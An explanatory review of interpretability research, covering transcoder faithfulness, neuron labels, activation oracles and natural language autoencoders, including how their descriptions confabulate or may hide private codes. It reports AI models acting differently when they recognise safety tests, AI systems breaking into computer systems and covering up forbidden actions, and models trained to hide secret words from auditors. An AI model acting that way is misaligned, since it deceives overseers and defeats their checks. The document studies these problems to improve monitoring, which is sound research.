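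The lookup feature for 6 and 9 was also active in texts with no visible sum. One was a list of scientific references, where the feature was active as Haiku predicted the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Haiku was in effect adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal's first volume, to get 1995. A labeller who saw only passages like this might well have called it a citation feature. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one that adds two numbers ending in 9, the predicted year changed to 1998, as their interpretation implied.

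That swap is good evidence for the lookup step. The evidence that Haiku doesn't carry is weaker, because it depends on the graph having no carrying feature, and a step that the transcoder had failed to learn would end up in the error terms. The same team had this problem when they studied how Haiku writes rhyming couplets. In about half the poems, they found features for the rhyme word before the line began. For the rest, they couldn't tell whether the model hadn't planned the rhyme or the transcoder had missed the features.

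Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples come from that quarter, and they say even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. These limits matter more to an auditor, who has to explain one particular bad answer, than to a scientist, who can choose another prompt.

Every graph of this kind contains error terms that have no labels and no arrows leading into them, so a reader can't trace what caused them. *What is the functional role of SAE errors* reports that they often carry a substantial share of the influence on the output, especially for complex or unusual prompts. The graphs also don't explain the attention patterns, which the method takes as given. When Haiku completes a sentence asking for the opposite of "small", a crucial link between the features for "antonym"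 and "large" works by changing where the model attends, so the graph doesn't show it.

### Right answer, wrong route

A transcoder learns to match outputs, and it could do so by a different method from the model's. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, a note Anthropic published in July 2025, describes how transcoders go wrong in this way. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* examines one form of the problem in a small network of true-or-false steps whose computation the researchers already knew. The cross-layer transcoder could replace a chain of several steps with a sum of single steps, which gave the right outputs but left the chain out of the explanation.

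The Dallas prompt illustrates why this happens. Suppose a model turns "Dallas" into "Texas" at one layer and "Texas" into "Austin" at the next. A transcoder that followed the same steps would need two active features. But a cross-layer feature can write to several layers, so one feature that detects "Dallas" could write "Texas" at the first layer and "Austin" at the second. Both outputs would be correct, and the penalty on active features would favour this solution because it uses only one. The graph would then show Dallas leading straight to Austin, although the model went through Texas.

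The study found that commonly used penalties can push transcoders this way. It also reports preliminary evidence from real language models, where single-layer and cross-layer transcoders sometimes produced sharply different accounts of the same behaviour.

The swap that produced "Sacramento" shows that the route through Texas exists in Haiku itself, but not whether the shortcut beside it belongs to Haiku or comes from the transcoder. Some experiments of this kind also give weaker evidence than others. To change a feature, Lindsey and colleagues hold the activations up to a chosen layer at set values, so some effects on other features before that layer must agree with the graph whatever the model does. They therefore rely most on changes in the words the model produces.

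*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends comparison with an untrained network. Researchers have made this comparison for sparse autoencoders by training them on transformers with random weights. They found that the usual summary scores are often too crude to show whether an autoencoder has found anything complex that the model learned. Some of the structure an autoencoder finds may come from the text itself, and random networks may add more.

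Some features of trained models clearly reflect learned computation, so the result counts against the scores more than against the method. A high average score for labels is poor evidence that the labels describe what a model learned. This objection applies much less to an experiment like the one with Texas and California, because a network with random weights hasn't learned any state capitals.

### The return to neurons

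Error terms, absorption and invented shortcuts all arise because researchers explain a second, trained model instead of the original. Studying the original model's own neurons would avoid these problems, if those neurons are readable.

Arora and colleagues compared neurons with sparse autoencoder features on a grammar task, using Llama 3.1 8B. After "The parents", the model should prefer "are" to "is". The researchers picked out the neurons that contributed most to this preference and set all the others to their average values. They scored the selected set, or circuit, with the formula

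faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(model) − m(nothing))

where m is the strength of the preference, and "nothing" means that every neuron is at its average. If the full model scores 5, the circuit 4.6 and the fully averaged model 1, faithfulness is 3.6 / 4 = 0.9. They also checked that the preference disappeared when they averaged the circuit and left everything else alone.

About 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect results on both measures, roughly as few as the number of autoencoder features needed. Earlier comparisons had put neurons at a disadvantage because they used the output of the feed-forward step, where the neurons' contributions are already mixed together. Using the neurons before this mixing gave circuits about a hundred times smaller, and a better method of estimating each neuron's contribution closed the remaining gap with autoencoder features. Arora and colleagues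 then repeated the state-capital experiment and found small sets of neurons that map a city to its state. Steering these neurons changed the model's answer. The two-step route therefore doesn't seem to be an artefact of transcoders, although this experiment used a different model.

Whether each neuron has a meaning that fits in a label is a separate question. In 2023, an automated project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found about 1.7 percent of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure. Cammarata recently estimated that in Qwen3-32B, 90 percent of neuron poles have one main job, about 7 percent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent are not yet understood.

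Cammarata attributes much of the apparent muddle in neurons to how they develop during training. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the end result might think the neuron combined unrelated things. The percentages depend on what counts as one job and on how weak an activation the researcher tries to explain, and Cammarata treats them as a rough guide.

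*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper, offers a firmer test of the labels. AI agents ran experiments on the neurons of the model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and wrote descriptions of them. Given a neuron's description, a judge model could tell passages that make the neuron fire from random text with 95 percent accuracy. This is fairly easy, because any passage on the right topic stands out from random text.

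In a harder test, the team switched off a neuron, which made the model's predictions worse, and then filled in the values that a judge had guessed from the description alone. Where the neuron fires strongly, this reversed 73 percent of the repairable damage. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons do mix meanings.

They also found that removing the weakest 92.2 percent of the model's neuron activations on each token raised prediction error by 2.9 percent. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its many feed-forward blocks, called experts. The 92.2 percent figure covers only these experts and leaves out another block that processes every token. inneratom-ai calculates that with that block included, the model keeps about 18 percent of its active neurons under the same rule, compared with 7.8 percent in the original count.

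Neurons also work reasonably well in practice. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) chose neurons using their descriptions, the texts that activate them and what they add to the output, without training a new tool. These neurons detected harmful text better than keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Using neurons to steer the models' behaviour worked about as well as using trained methods.

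Good labels for most neurons would remove the need for a stand-in, but they wouldn't make a large computation any smaller. Two hundred neurons can account for the choice between "is" and "are" in sentences built from a template, but nobody has shown that a comparably short list would explain why a coding agent chose one plan over another. Shone and Dunlap found that they usually had to change many neurons to make a model get even a single fact wrong, although most of these neurons represented concepts related to the fact.

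### Two teams change their aim

By the time this case for neurons appeared, Google DeepMind's interpretability team, one of the largest, had already given up complete explanation as its main goal. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced that the team had moved from reverse-engineering whole networks to problems where partial understanding might improve safety.

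This was largely because of their experience with sparse autoencoders. The team had spent much of 2024 on them and had found designs that reconstructed activations more accurately for a given number of active features. But they didn't know how useful a smaller error was, or how small it had to be before an explanation became reliable.

The researchers learned more when they tried the method on practical tasks. They had predicted that a classifier built on a few readable features would handle unfamiliar data better than other classifiers, but this was mostly false. Results were also poor for unlearning, the attempt to remove particular knowledge from a model. Nanda (2025) concludes in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that sparse autoencoders are good at suggesting explanations researchers hadn't thought of, which makes them useful in audits, but that simpler methods beat them when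 researchers already know what concept they are looking for.

The team's favourite example of the new approach came from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had misbehaved in 0 percent of cases in a set of safety tests, apparently because it recognised them as tests. Researchers compared its activations on prompts saying it was in a test with those on prompts saying it was talking to a real user, then subtracted the difference from its activations while it took the tests again. The rate of misbehaviour rose to about 8 percent. They did this without a dictionary of features or a graph.

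Nanda and colleagues don't claim that ambitious work is useless or should stop. One reader, commenting on the post, objected that the most important discoveries rarely come from researchers who can say in advance what their work will be useful for, citing Newton and Darwin. The team's answer is to allow open-ended exploration but test it against a concrete task before long. In his talk, Nanda suggests checking after about two weeks.

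Anthropic's interpretability team announced a similar change a year later. According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), the team had aimed to fully understand the mechanisms of neural networks by breaking them into readable components, but now gives priority to work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so reading their output catches less. Another is that AI systems had broken into real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators needed to know why.

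The team is also pursuing research that describes a model's cognition at different levels of abstraction. Because models' written output is becoming less informative, Lindsey thinks improving monitors that inspect their activations directly is more urgent.

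## Translating activations into sentences

Sparse autoencoders and attribution graphs leave a reader with many labels and arrows to interpret. Some researchers try to avoid that work by having a language model describe an activation in ordinary English. The simplest methods, such as Patchscopes and SelfIE, need no training. A researcher inserts an activation from one model into a second model's processing of a prompt, in place of a word, and the second model continues the text. The results depend heavily on the prompt's wording and the inserted activation's magnitude. Training the second model helps a lot, but this requires activations paired with correct descriptions, and nobody has a list of what a model's activations mean.

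### Questions with known answers

In *LatentQA*, Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024) avoided this problem by using conversations in which an instruction tells an assistant how to behave, such as to talk like a pirate. They recorded the model's activations and trained a second model, the decoder, to answer questions about them, such as what tone the assistant was using. The instruction supplied the right answer. In some examples, the decoder received activations only from the conversation after the instruction, so it had to detect the instruction's effect on later words.

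Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, extended this to about a million examples. They kept the questions about instructions and added yes-or-no questions from existing datasets, such as whether a film review is positive. They also asked for the words just before or after the place where an activation came from, which any text can supply without anyone writing an answer. They call a model with this training an activation oracle. To put an activation v into the oracle's prompt, they add it to the oracle's own activation h at a placeholder word:

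h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

The bars mean the length of a vector. If h has length 10 and v has length 50, the formula adds one fifth of v. This scaling gives activations from different layers a suitable strength.

In all these examples, the researchers could get the answer from a text. They had no such source for, say, an intention a model had formed without instruction, so an oracle that answers a question about one is extrapolating from questions about tone, sentiment and neighbouring words.

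The decoder may also be recovering the input text from the activations and then working out the answer itself. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested this with factual questions, such as which currency a country uses. A Llama model given only the text and the question got 64 percent right on average. A decoder trained by Pan and colleagues' method and given the activations also got 64 percent. When the decoder and the model under study had different knowledge, the decoder often answered from its own knowledge.

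Karvonen and colleagues tried a version of that harder test. They trained models on invented biographies of 100 people, then gave the models a prompt containing only a name, such as "My name is Maria Silva". An oracle that had never seen the biographies had to name details such as the person's favourite food or sport. Oracles for open models got about 14 percent right, compared with about 5 percent without oracle training, and the oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 got 35 percent. So oracles can recover some knowledge that isn't in the prompt, but most of these answers were wrong. Karvonen and colleagues add that their training didn't teach oracles to express uncertainty, so they often answer even when they have little evidence.

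### A round trip through text

The natural language autoencoder (NLA) does not need known answers. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one model to describe an activation and another to rebuild the activation from the description. They count a description as good if the rebuilt activation is close to the original.

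The model that writes the description is called the activation verbalizer. It starts as a copy of the target, the model under study. The researchers prompt it to describe a vector. The prompt contains a placeholder word, and they replace the list of numbers representing that word with the activation. The verbalizer writes four or five short passages without seeing the text the target was processing.

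The activation reconstructor sees only this description. It is a copy of the target cut off after the layer that the activation came from. It processes the description, and a learned formula converts its own activation at the last word into an estimate of the original. Training adjusts both models to reduce the loss

L = average of ‖h − AR(z)‖²

where h is the original activation, z is the verbalizer's text and AR(z) is the reconstruction. The team first rescales the vectors to length 1, so the error depends only on the angle between them. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) gives the range: 0 for a perfect reconstruction, 2 for a vector at right angles to the original and 4 for one pointing the opposite way.

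To report results, the team converts the loss into the fraction of variance explained, or FVE:

FVE = 1 − L / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the average activation, so the denominator is the error from guessing the average every time. If that error is 0.8 and the reconstructions have an error of 0.24, the FVE is 1 − 0.24/0.8 = 0.7. The formula compares only vectors, so an FVE of 0.7 doesn't mean that 70 percent of the description is true.

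Unmodified copies of the target can't serve as the verbalizer or the reconstructor. The verbalizer writes nonsense because it was never trained to take an activation from a later layer in the place of a word. The team therefore began with a warm start. They cut off texts at random points and asked Claude Opus 4.5 to list the features a language model would most need to predict what came next. For a passage on Korean history that broke off at "Annals of the Jos", Claude's list included the need to complete the name "Joseon". The team then trained the verbalizer to produce these summaries from the target's activations, and the reconstructor to produce the activations from the summaries. This gave an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4. According to the forum post *how robust are natural language autoencoders*, the team used about 500,000 texts. The summaries are Claude's guesses about what the target might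 be computing, and the team acknowledges that they introduce unknown biases.

The next stage uses reinforcement learning, in which a model tries different outputs and training makes the better-scoring ones more likely. In the open-model version, the verbalizer writes several descriptions of each activation, and the reward for each description is its reconstruction error with the sign reversed. The reconstructor also learns to rebuild the activations from these descriptions. This stage raised the FVE to between 0.6 and 0.8. For Gemma 3 27B, an open model, raising the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71 took a day and a half on 16 specialised processors.

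An NLA can suggest things that an investigator hadn't thought to ask about. Asking an oracle whether a model took the user for a Russian speaker already suggests an answer, whereas a verbalizer that mentions Russian does so without that hint. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained oracles and found that rewording a question could shift the oracles' scores by 10 percent either way. But an NLA writes up to about 500 tokens for every activation, so reading every position becomes impractical for transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens.

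### What the score leaves out

The loss doesn't require the description to be true, or even to be in English. In some early experiments without the warm start, the text became gibberish while the FVE kept rising, because the reconstructor had learned to decode the gibberish. The warm start gives the verbalizer a readable style to begin with, and reinforcement learning includes a penalty for moving far from that style.

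Readable text could still carry the wrong meaning. Suppose the verbalizer always wrote "penalised" where an English speaker would write "rewarded", and vice versa, and the reconstructor had learned to undo the swap. The reconstructions would be just as good, but the text would mislead anyone who read it. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, proves that no reconstruction score can rule out such private conventions.

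Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden codes by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their parts and translating them into French. The FVE fell only slightly, so the reconstructor wasn't relying much on exact wording. But a code that swapped the meanings of words might survive this test if the swap extended to synonyms and translations. Denamganaï instead gave descriptions to a reconstructor that hadn't trained with the verbalizer. For an NLA trained on the model Qwen2.5-7B, the new reconstructor did no worse than the original. For one trained on Gemma-3-12B, the original did better in some tests, which suggests that it and the verbalizer had developed some private conventions.

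False text can also score well without any code. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, imagine a description stating that an activation occurs around words like "sorry" and "unfortunately" and reflects a decision to soften bad news. The mention of those words may be enough for the reconstructor to find the right activation. If so, the verbalizer could replace the claim about a decision with a false one without lowering the score. Denamganaï cites an experiment that gives this argument some support. Researchers warm-started an NLA on implausible claims, and it reconstructed activations nearly as well as the standard version, although judges found only about a tenth as many of its claims plausible.

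The descriptions do become more informative in practice. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested NLAs for three Claude models on five tasks with known answers, and performance improved as the FVE rose, although on one task the gain for Opus 4.6 was only from 83 to 86 percent. But better reconstruction doesn't always produce more useful text. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) trained NLAs on the small model Qwen3-8B for 500 rounds. Scores on all their tests improved over the first 100 rounds. After that, reconstruction kept improving, but the descriptions became less likely to reveal how the model had solved a maths problem or which historical period a book came from. They suggest the verbalizer may have replaced these details with others that helped the reconstructor more.

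### Changing a rabbit into a mouse

If a description captures something the target uses, editing the description should make it possible to change the target's behaviour predictably. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried this on Claude Opus 4.6 with a poem earlier researchers had used to study planning in Haiku. The prompt asks for a rhyming couplet and gives the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Opus usually ends the next line with "rabbit".

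The team took the activation at the line break, before Opus had written any of the second line. The verbalizer's text repeatedly mentioned a rabbit and offered possible endings such as "Because he was a greedy rabbit". It also included invented details, such as a line about a white jacket that wasn't in the prompt. The team replaced "rabbit" with "mouse" throughout, "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese". They passed the original and edited texts through the reconstructor and subtracted one result from the other:

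Δ = AR(edited text) − AR(original text)

Subtraction removes whatever the two reconstructions have in common, leaving a direction that represents the edit. They added this direction to the real activation at the line break, with a number α setting its strength:

h → h + α‖h‖ · Δ/‖Δ‖

When α was 0.5 or more, Opus stopped ending the line with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. One completion compared the man's hunger to "a ferocious mouse". The change worked cleanly only about half the time. Some of the other lines were odd, including one about a mouse in the house of a cat.

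The activation at the line break therefore affects a rhyme that comes several words later, and the reconstructor can turn an edit to the description into a change in the activation that has roughly the expected effect. The evidence that Opus had already planned "rabbit" is weaker, because adding a "mouse" direction might make the next line more likely to mention mice regardless of what the activation originally represented. The experiment also tests only the edited words, so it doesn't show whether the rest of the description is accurate.

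A more direct test is to replace the whole activation with the reconstruction of the edited text. This didn't change the rhyme on Opus, but it consistently produced "mouse" on Claude Haiku 3.5, where the team used an NLA for the layer at which earlier work had located the planning. The choice of layer may therefore partly explain the failure on Opus, though the team thinks it's also possible that the plan is spread over several words or that the reconstruction is too imprecise.

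An NLA of the original design can miss information held at layers other than the one it reads. Bazzani and Mossing gave the verbalizer activations from 28 layers, but the reconstructor still rebuilt only one of them. This version was better at finding secret words in a group of test models whose words were easier to recover from early layers, and it roughly matched or beat the original on most other tests.

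To address the worry that the edit had simply promoted the word "mouse", Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran a second experiment. They gave Opus a system prompt with a formula that rewarded even numbers, and asked it for a random odd number. It almost always gave an even one. They edited the NLA's descriptions so that even numbers were penalised, built a direction from the edits as before, and added it at a single position in the prompt. Opus then gave odd numbers more often than when they added a random direction of the same kind. The edit only changed reward to penalty, so it couldn't have worked just by making a particular answer word more likely.

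The team takes this as evidence that the description captured a belief about the reward, which Opus then used to choose a number. Šekrst and Geld accept that the altered activation influences the choice but think "belief" is too strong a word. They argue that the added direction may work like an extra instruction in the prompt, and that a representation of the task instructions would respond to it in the same way as a belief. Small changes to the prompt also alter how often Opus gives even numbers, and the team found that the experiment didn't seem to replicate on the public version of Opus.

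This dispute matters more to an investigator looking for a motive than to one looking for the part of the input that drives a behaviour, since both readings identify that part as the reward formula. Anthropic's announcement of the method, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), describes it as turning Claude's thoughts into text, but also advises reading the output for themes and checking findings by other methods.

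### Training a model to describe its own computations

Researchers can also take training answers from experiments on the model itself. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) used three kinds of answer: labels for a model's features, the results of swapping activations between prompts, and the results of removing part of a prompt. They kept the model under study fixed and fine-tuned a copy to explain it, then compared that copy with other models trained to explain the same model.

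In the swapping task, the explainer predicts whether an activation taken from "Rome is the capital of" will change how the target completes "Paris is the capital of" and, if so, what the new answer will be. With Qwen3-8B as the target, a trained copy of Qwen was exactly right 64.0 percent of the time, compared with 54.1 percent for a trained Llama model and 5.0 percent for Qwen without this training.

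The gap was wider for multiple-choice questions containing a hint such as "Hint: A", where the explainer had to predict how the target would answer without the hint. The copy of Qwen scored 83.4 percent and Llama 58.1 percent. The copy probably shares the target's knowledge and mistakes, so it might predict well partly by answering the question itself. In that case, its accuracy would not show that it had examined its own computation.

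The results for feature labels suggest that a model's similarity to the target matters more than whether it is the target. When Llama 3.1 8B was the target, an AI judge scored that model's descriptions of its own features at 76.2 out of 100 and those from the closely related Llama 3 8B at 77.0. The much larger Llama 3.1 70B scored only 63.9. Its activations have a different size, so it needed a learned conversion to read the smaller model's. Its score rose to 74.1 when the researchers trained the conversion separately beforehand, which means that much of its disadvantage came from the difficulty of converting between the two models' activations.

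The training answers also differ in quality. Feature labels come from automated tools, so a model trained to reproduce them may learn their mistakes. Even so, the trained model's descriptions predicted feature activity slightly better than the original labels did. The answers about swapped activations and removed hints are measured outcomes, so a researcher who doubts one of the model's predictions about them can run the experiment. Li and colleagues recommend such checks whenever the stakes are high.

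## Whether the translated sentences are true

An NLA's description usually mixes claims about the target model's input text with claims about how the model was processing it. Anyone who has the text can check the claims about it. Claims about processing are much harder to check, so most studies of whether NLA descriptions are true have started with claims about the text.

### Checking descriptions against the text

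Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 on ordinary documents. A smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, split each description into separate claims and checked them against the document. A specific claim that the document doesn't support is called a confabulation. Claims about a passage's general theme were right more often than claims about details such as quotations. For a passage on Korean history, the description got the subject right but included the false claim that the passage referred to the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a chronicle. Most false claims were, like this one, related to the subject.

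The team also compared the descriptions of the last ten tokens of each document. A claim that appeared at several positions was more likely to be true than one that appeared only once. These patterns support Anthropic's advice to read NLA output for themes. A repeated claim can still be false, because the same verbalizer describes every position and may make the same mistake at each.

On average, deleting a true claim from a description increased the reconstruction error more than deleting a false one, but the effect was too noisy to show whether any particular claim was true. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, although one might expect it to fall if true claims help reconstruction more. The quality of the writing steadily declined.

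The team also found no sign in its rewriting tests that a hidden code develops during training, because the small loss from paraphrasing or translation didn't grow. Removing contradictory claims and cutting the description to two or three sentences each caused much larger losses. Both edits discard information as well as wording, so the team doesn't count these losses as evidence of a code.

*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) has the best measurements of confabulation in NLAs that outsiders can use. It covers the four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models. An AI judge compared each description with the source text and marked each assertion supported, contradicted or unsupported. Depending on the NLA, between 76 and 93 percent of assertions were contradicted or unsupported, and those assertions took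 up more than half of each NLA's output.

The descriptions were still informative. An AI judge given only the description correctly answered 79 to 86 percent of classification questions about the source text, such as its topic, sentiment or tense. When it had to pick the text's real continuation from ten candidates, it was right at least 96 percent of the time.

One of their examples shows how both results can be true. In the source text, Jonn Hart is the stage name of Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description gave the person's real name as Kristopher Ellis, then Scott Gellell, then Tracy Ellzell. All three names are wrong, but a reader would still learn that the text is about someone's real name, which is enough to answer a question about the topic.

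To test for finer detail, Lek and colleagues wrote questions whose answers differ between two similar texts, such as who lent the book in "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book". Without a description, the judge could only guess between two options. With the right description, the judge gave the correct answer a probability of roughly 60 to 67 percent before reinforcement learning and 68 to 82 percent late in training, averaged on a logarithmic scale. The descriptions therefore carry some specific information, and training adds to it.

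Training also made them less reliable. Lek and colleagues retrained NLAs for three open models, Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-3-12B and Apertus-v1.5-8B, using the original method. An index of confabulation rose with the FVE, at correlations of 0.78 to 0.96.

The index averages two ratios, each comparing a later stage of training with the start: one for the share of assertions that are unsupported or contradicted, and one for the number of writing defects per description. Suppose the share of bad assertions rises from 72 to 83 percent, and defects rise from 0.6 to 1.5. The index is then (1.15 + 2.5) / 2, or about 1.8, and most of the increase comes from writing defects. The measured rise in confabulation alone was at most 11 percentage points. The correlations also don't show that better reconstruction causes confabulation, because anything that changes steadily during training will correlate with FVE.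 Lek and colleagues leave open whether better reconstruction has to come with more confabulation.

Their result still differs from the flat rate that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found. The two teams used different target models, judges and warm-start summary writers, and any of these differences could explain the discrepancy.

### Information that the reward misses

Lek and colleagues also identify a weakness in the training objective. The reconstructor can output only one guess, so a description can narrow down the possibilities without increasing the reward.

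Suppose an activation has only two numbers and is equally likely to be any of four vectors: right (1, 0), left (−1, 0), up (0, 1) or down (0, −1). The reconstructor must guess a vector of length 1, and the penalty is the squared distance from the truth. The lowest average penalty it can achieve is

2 − 2‖μ‖

where μ is the average of the vectors that the description leaves possible. With no description, the four vectors average to zero, so the penalty is 2.

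Now suppose the verbalizer writes "horizontal". This is true and rules out half the possibilities, but right and left also average to zero. If the reconstructor guesses "right", the penalty is 0 half the time and 4 the other half, so the average is still 2. "Right or up" is just as informative, but its two directions average to (0.5, 0.5), which lowers the penalty to about 0.59. Training therefore rewards "right or up" but not "horizontal".

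Flow-NLA, their alternative, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation along with the description and trains it to remove the noise. The noisy copy is

x = a·h + b·ε

where h is the activation, ε is random noise, and a and b set how much of each goes in. Take the case where the truth is right, b is 0.6 times a, and the noisy copy happens to be a × (0.55, 0.5). This lies almost as close to up as to right. Without a description, the best estimate is a compromise, about (0.48, 0.41), with a squared error of 0.44. The description "horizontal" eliminates up, so the best estimate becomes (0.91, 0) and the error drops to less than 0.01.

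Flow-NLA adds up the denoising errors over a wide range of noise levels and rewards the verbalizer for making the total small. Intermediate levels matter most, because the reconstructor can recover the activation without the description when there is almost no noise, and is back to making a single guess when there is almost nothing but noise. In the four-vector example, the new reward is higher for "horizontal" than for an empty description by about log 2, the information gained by halving the possibilities.

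This argument explains why the new reward is more sensitive to information, but not why it should reduce confabulation, which Lek and colleagues treat as an empirical question. In their experiments, most assertions were unsupported or contradicted even with Flow-NLA, but the share was lower than in their rerun of the original method. It fell from 77.8 to 60.8 percent for Gemma, from 83.7 to 71.9 percent for Qwen, and from 81.3 to 72.8 percent for Apertus. Accuracy on the classification questions stayed within about a point of the original method's. Flow-NLA was somewhat worse at predicting whether Qwen and Apertus would answer, refuse or ask for clarification, and somewhat better for Gemma.

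### Support in the text and truth about the activation

None of these percentages directly measures whether a description is true of the activation. In the carrot couplet, the NLA's description mentioned a rabbit before Opus had written the word, so a judge comparing the description with the text so far might well mark it as unsupported. Yet Opus usually went on to write "rabbit", so the description may have captured something real in the activation. A claim can also match the text but not the activation, for example if the verbalizer correctly guesses a detail that the activation doesn't contain.

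Lek and colleagues' judge skipped claims about hidden computation and predictions of the coming text, because they can't be checked against the source text. An auditor who wants to know what a model intends cares most about these claims. A high error rate on the claims that can be checked is a reason to distrust the skipped ones too, but it doesn't show how often the skipped ones are wrong.

Denamganaï draws on emergent communication, the study of how agents that must cooperate develop their own signals. In one standard game, a speaker describes an object and a listener tries to rebuild it. In another, the listener has to pick the object out from similar ones. NLA training corresponds to the rebuilding game, but an overseer deciding between a true account of a model and a plausible false one is playing the picking game. NLA training doesn't reward descriptions for ruling out similar alternatives,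 so Denamganaï predicted that descriptions would identify the right conversation but fail to separate true accounts of it from false ones.

The test used 96 conversations for Qwen2.5-7B and 93 for Gemma-3-12B. For each, a language model wrote short, true accounts of aspects such as the topic or the user's requests, then changed one or two claims in each to make up to eight false rivals. An AI judge read the NLA's description and chose an account. Because the wording of the accounts can give the answer away, Denamganaï also ran the test with a description from a different conversation, and measured how much of the remaining gap to a perfect score the right description closed:

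gain = (score − score with the wrong description) / (1 − score with the wrong description)

With Qwen's descriptions, the judge scored 0.615 against a baseline of 0.563, which is about 12 percent of the possible improvement. For Gemma, the figure was about 25 percent. A judge that read the conversation transcript instead gained 92 to 100 percent. When the rival accounts described other conversations, the judge reading Qwen's descriptions scored 0.857, compared with about 0.5 for guessing. These results fit the prediction.

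The verbalizer may be only part of the reason detail is missing, since each description came from a single activation near the end of a conversation. A simple statistical model trained to recover the conversation's content directly from that activation gained only 17 percent, and about 5 percent once the true account had been reworded. Other ways of turning the activation into text did little or no better than the NLA. An activation oracle for Gemma, asked only to describe the text, gave the judge a gain of 19 percent, and a list of the words most strongly associated with the activation gave at most 7 percent.

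An overseer who has the transcript doesn't need an NLA to learn what the conversation was about. Denamganaï therefore ran a second test on a fact about the model's processing, namely whether a hint had changed its answer. Qwen answered multiple-choice questions with a single letter, sometimes after a hint such as a professor's opinion. Some hints changed the answer, and others pointed to the answer Qwen would have given anyway. The transcripts look alike in both cases, and distinguishing them requires a run without the hint, which the judges didn't see.

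A linear probe, a simple classifier trained on labelled activations, could distinguish them, so the activations contained the information. But the NLA's descriptions never mentioned the hint, and the judges that read them gained no more than 8 percent. This test comes closer than the others to measuring whether descriptions of a computation are true, and these NLAs did badly on it. They explain fairly small models, though, and read one position each, so an NLA for a larger model or a different layer might do better.

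### When the translator supplies the answer

A description can also be wrong because it reflects what the translating model knows. Li and colleagues studied this problem in Patchscopes and in decoders trained to answer questions about activations, using models with 8 billion parameters. The decoder in their factual-question test might just have been recovering the input text, so they trained another model to reconstruct that text from a full layer of activations. An ordinary language model that read only these reconstructions matched the decoder on most question types.

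To remove this shortcut, the researchers trained target models on biographies of invented people. In one version, each person's country and tastes matched the associations of their name, and the decoder named the right country 72 percent of the time, although it had not been taught about these people. When the researchers shuffled the details among the names, its accuracy fell to 3 percent. When both the names and the details were fantasy, it fell to zero, even though the target model had learned the facts. The decoder had apparently been guessing from the names.

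They then reversed the setup, using a target that knew nothing about the fantasy people and a decoder that had learned about them. A faithful decoder should have reported none of their details, but this one named the "right" details 12 to 45 percent of the time, depending on the question. The decoder had learned at most ten possible values for each detail, so some of these hits may have been luck, but the rest must have come from its own knowledge.

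Activation oracles trained on more varied data recovered some facts about invented people, so the complete failure isn't inherent in reading activations. Li and colleagues also didn't test NLAs. An NLA's verbalizer starts as a copy of the target model, so the two have much the same knowledge. That makes large mismatches less likely, but it's also harder to tell whether a fact in the description came from the activation or the verbalizer's memory.

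*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) proposes a remedy that first reconstructs the source text from an activation without seeing any question, then has a separate model answer questions from the reconstruction alone. An investigator can read the reconstruction to check whether it contains a detail given in an answer. Zhao and colleagues report improvements of up to 17.1 percentage points on questions about the gist and 9.3 on questions about details over the best earlier method they tested, though they didn't compare their method with an NLA. Because the training rewards similarity to the source text, the method does more to address invented details than to show what the target adds to its input.

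### Blind spots and false confidence

*When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (Bersia and Gaintseva, 2026) found that training a translator on the model under suspicion can make it worse at interpreting that model, though an investigator might expect it to help. Bersia and Gaintseva trained copies of Qwen3-8B to keep a word secret, such as "moon", while giving hints about it. They then trained an activation oracle on each copy's activations.

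An oracle trained on the original Qwen model named the secret word 94 percent of the time. Oracles trained on copies with a different secret did so 71 percent of the time, and those trained on a copy with the same secret only 35 percent. These figures are for copies that were trained only on the word game and that would give hints. With copies trained to refuse, all the oracles did worse and the differences between them were smaller.

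A probe could still detect the word inside the oracle that failed to name it, and further experiments traced the failure to the later layers, where the oracle forms its answer. One plausible explanation is that the oracle learns to ignore a word present in every training activation, because it never helps to distinguish one correct answer from another. An oracle trained to audit a model might likewise learn to ignore a hidden goal that influences everything the model does.

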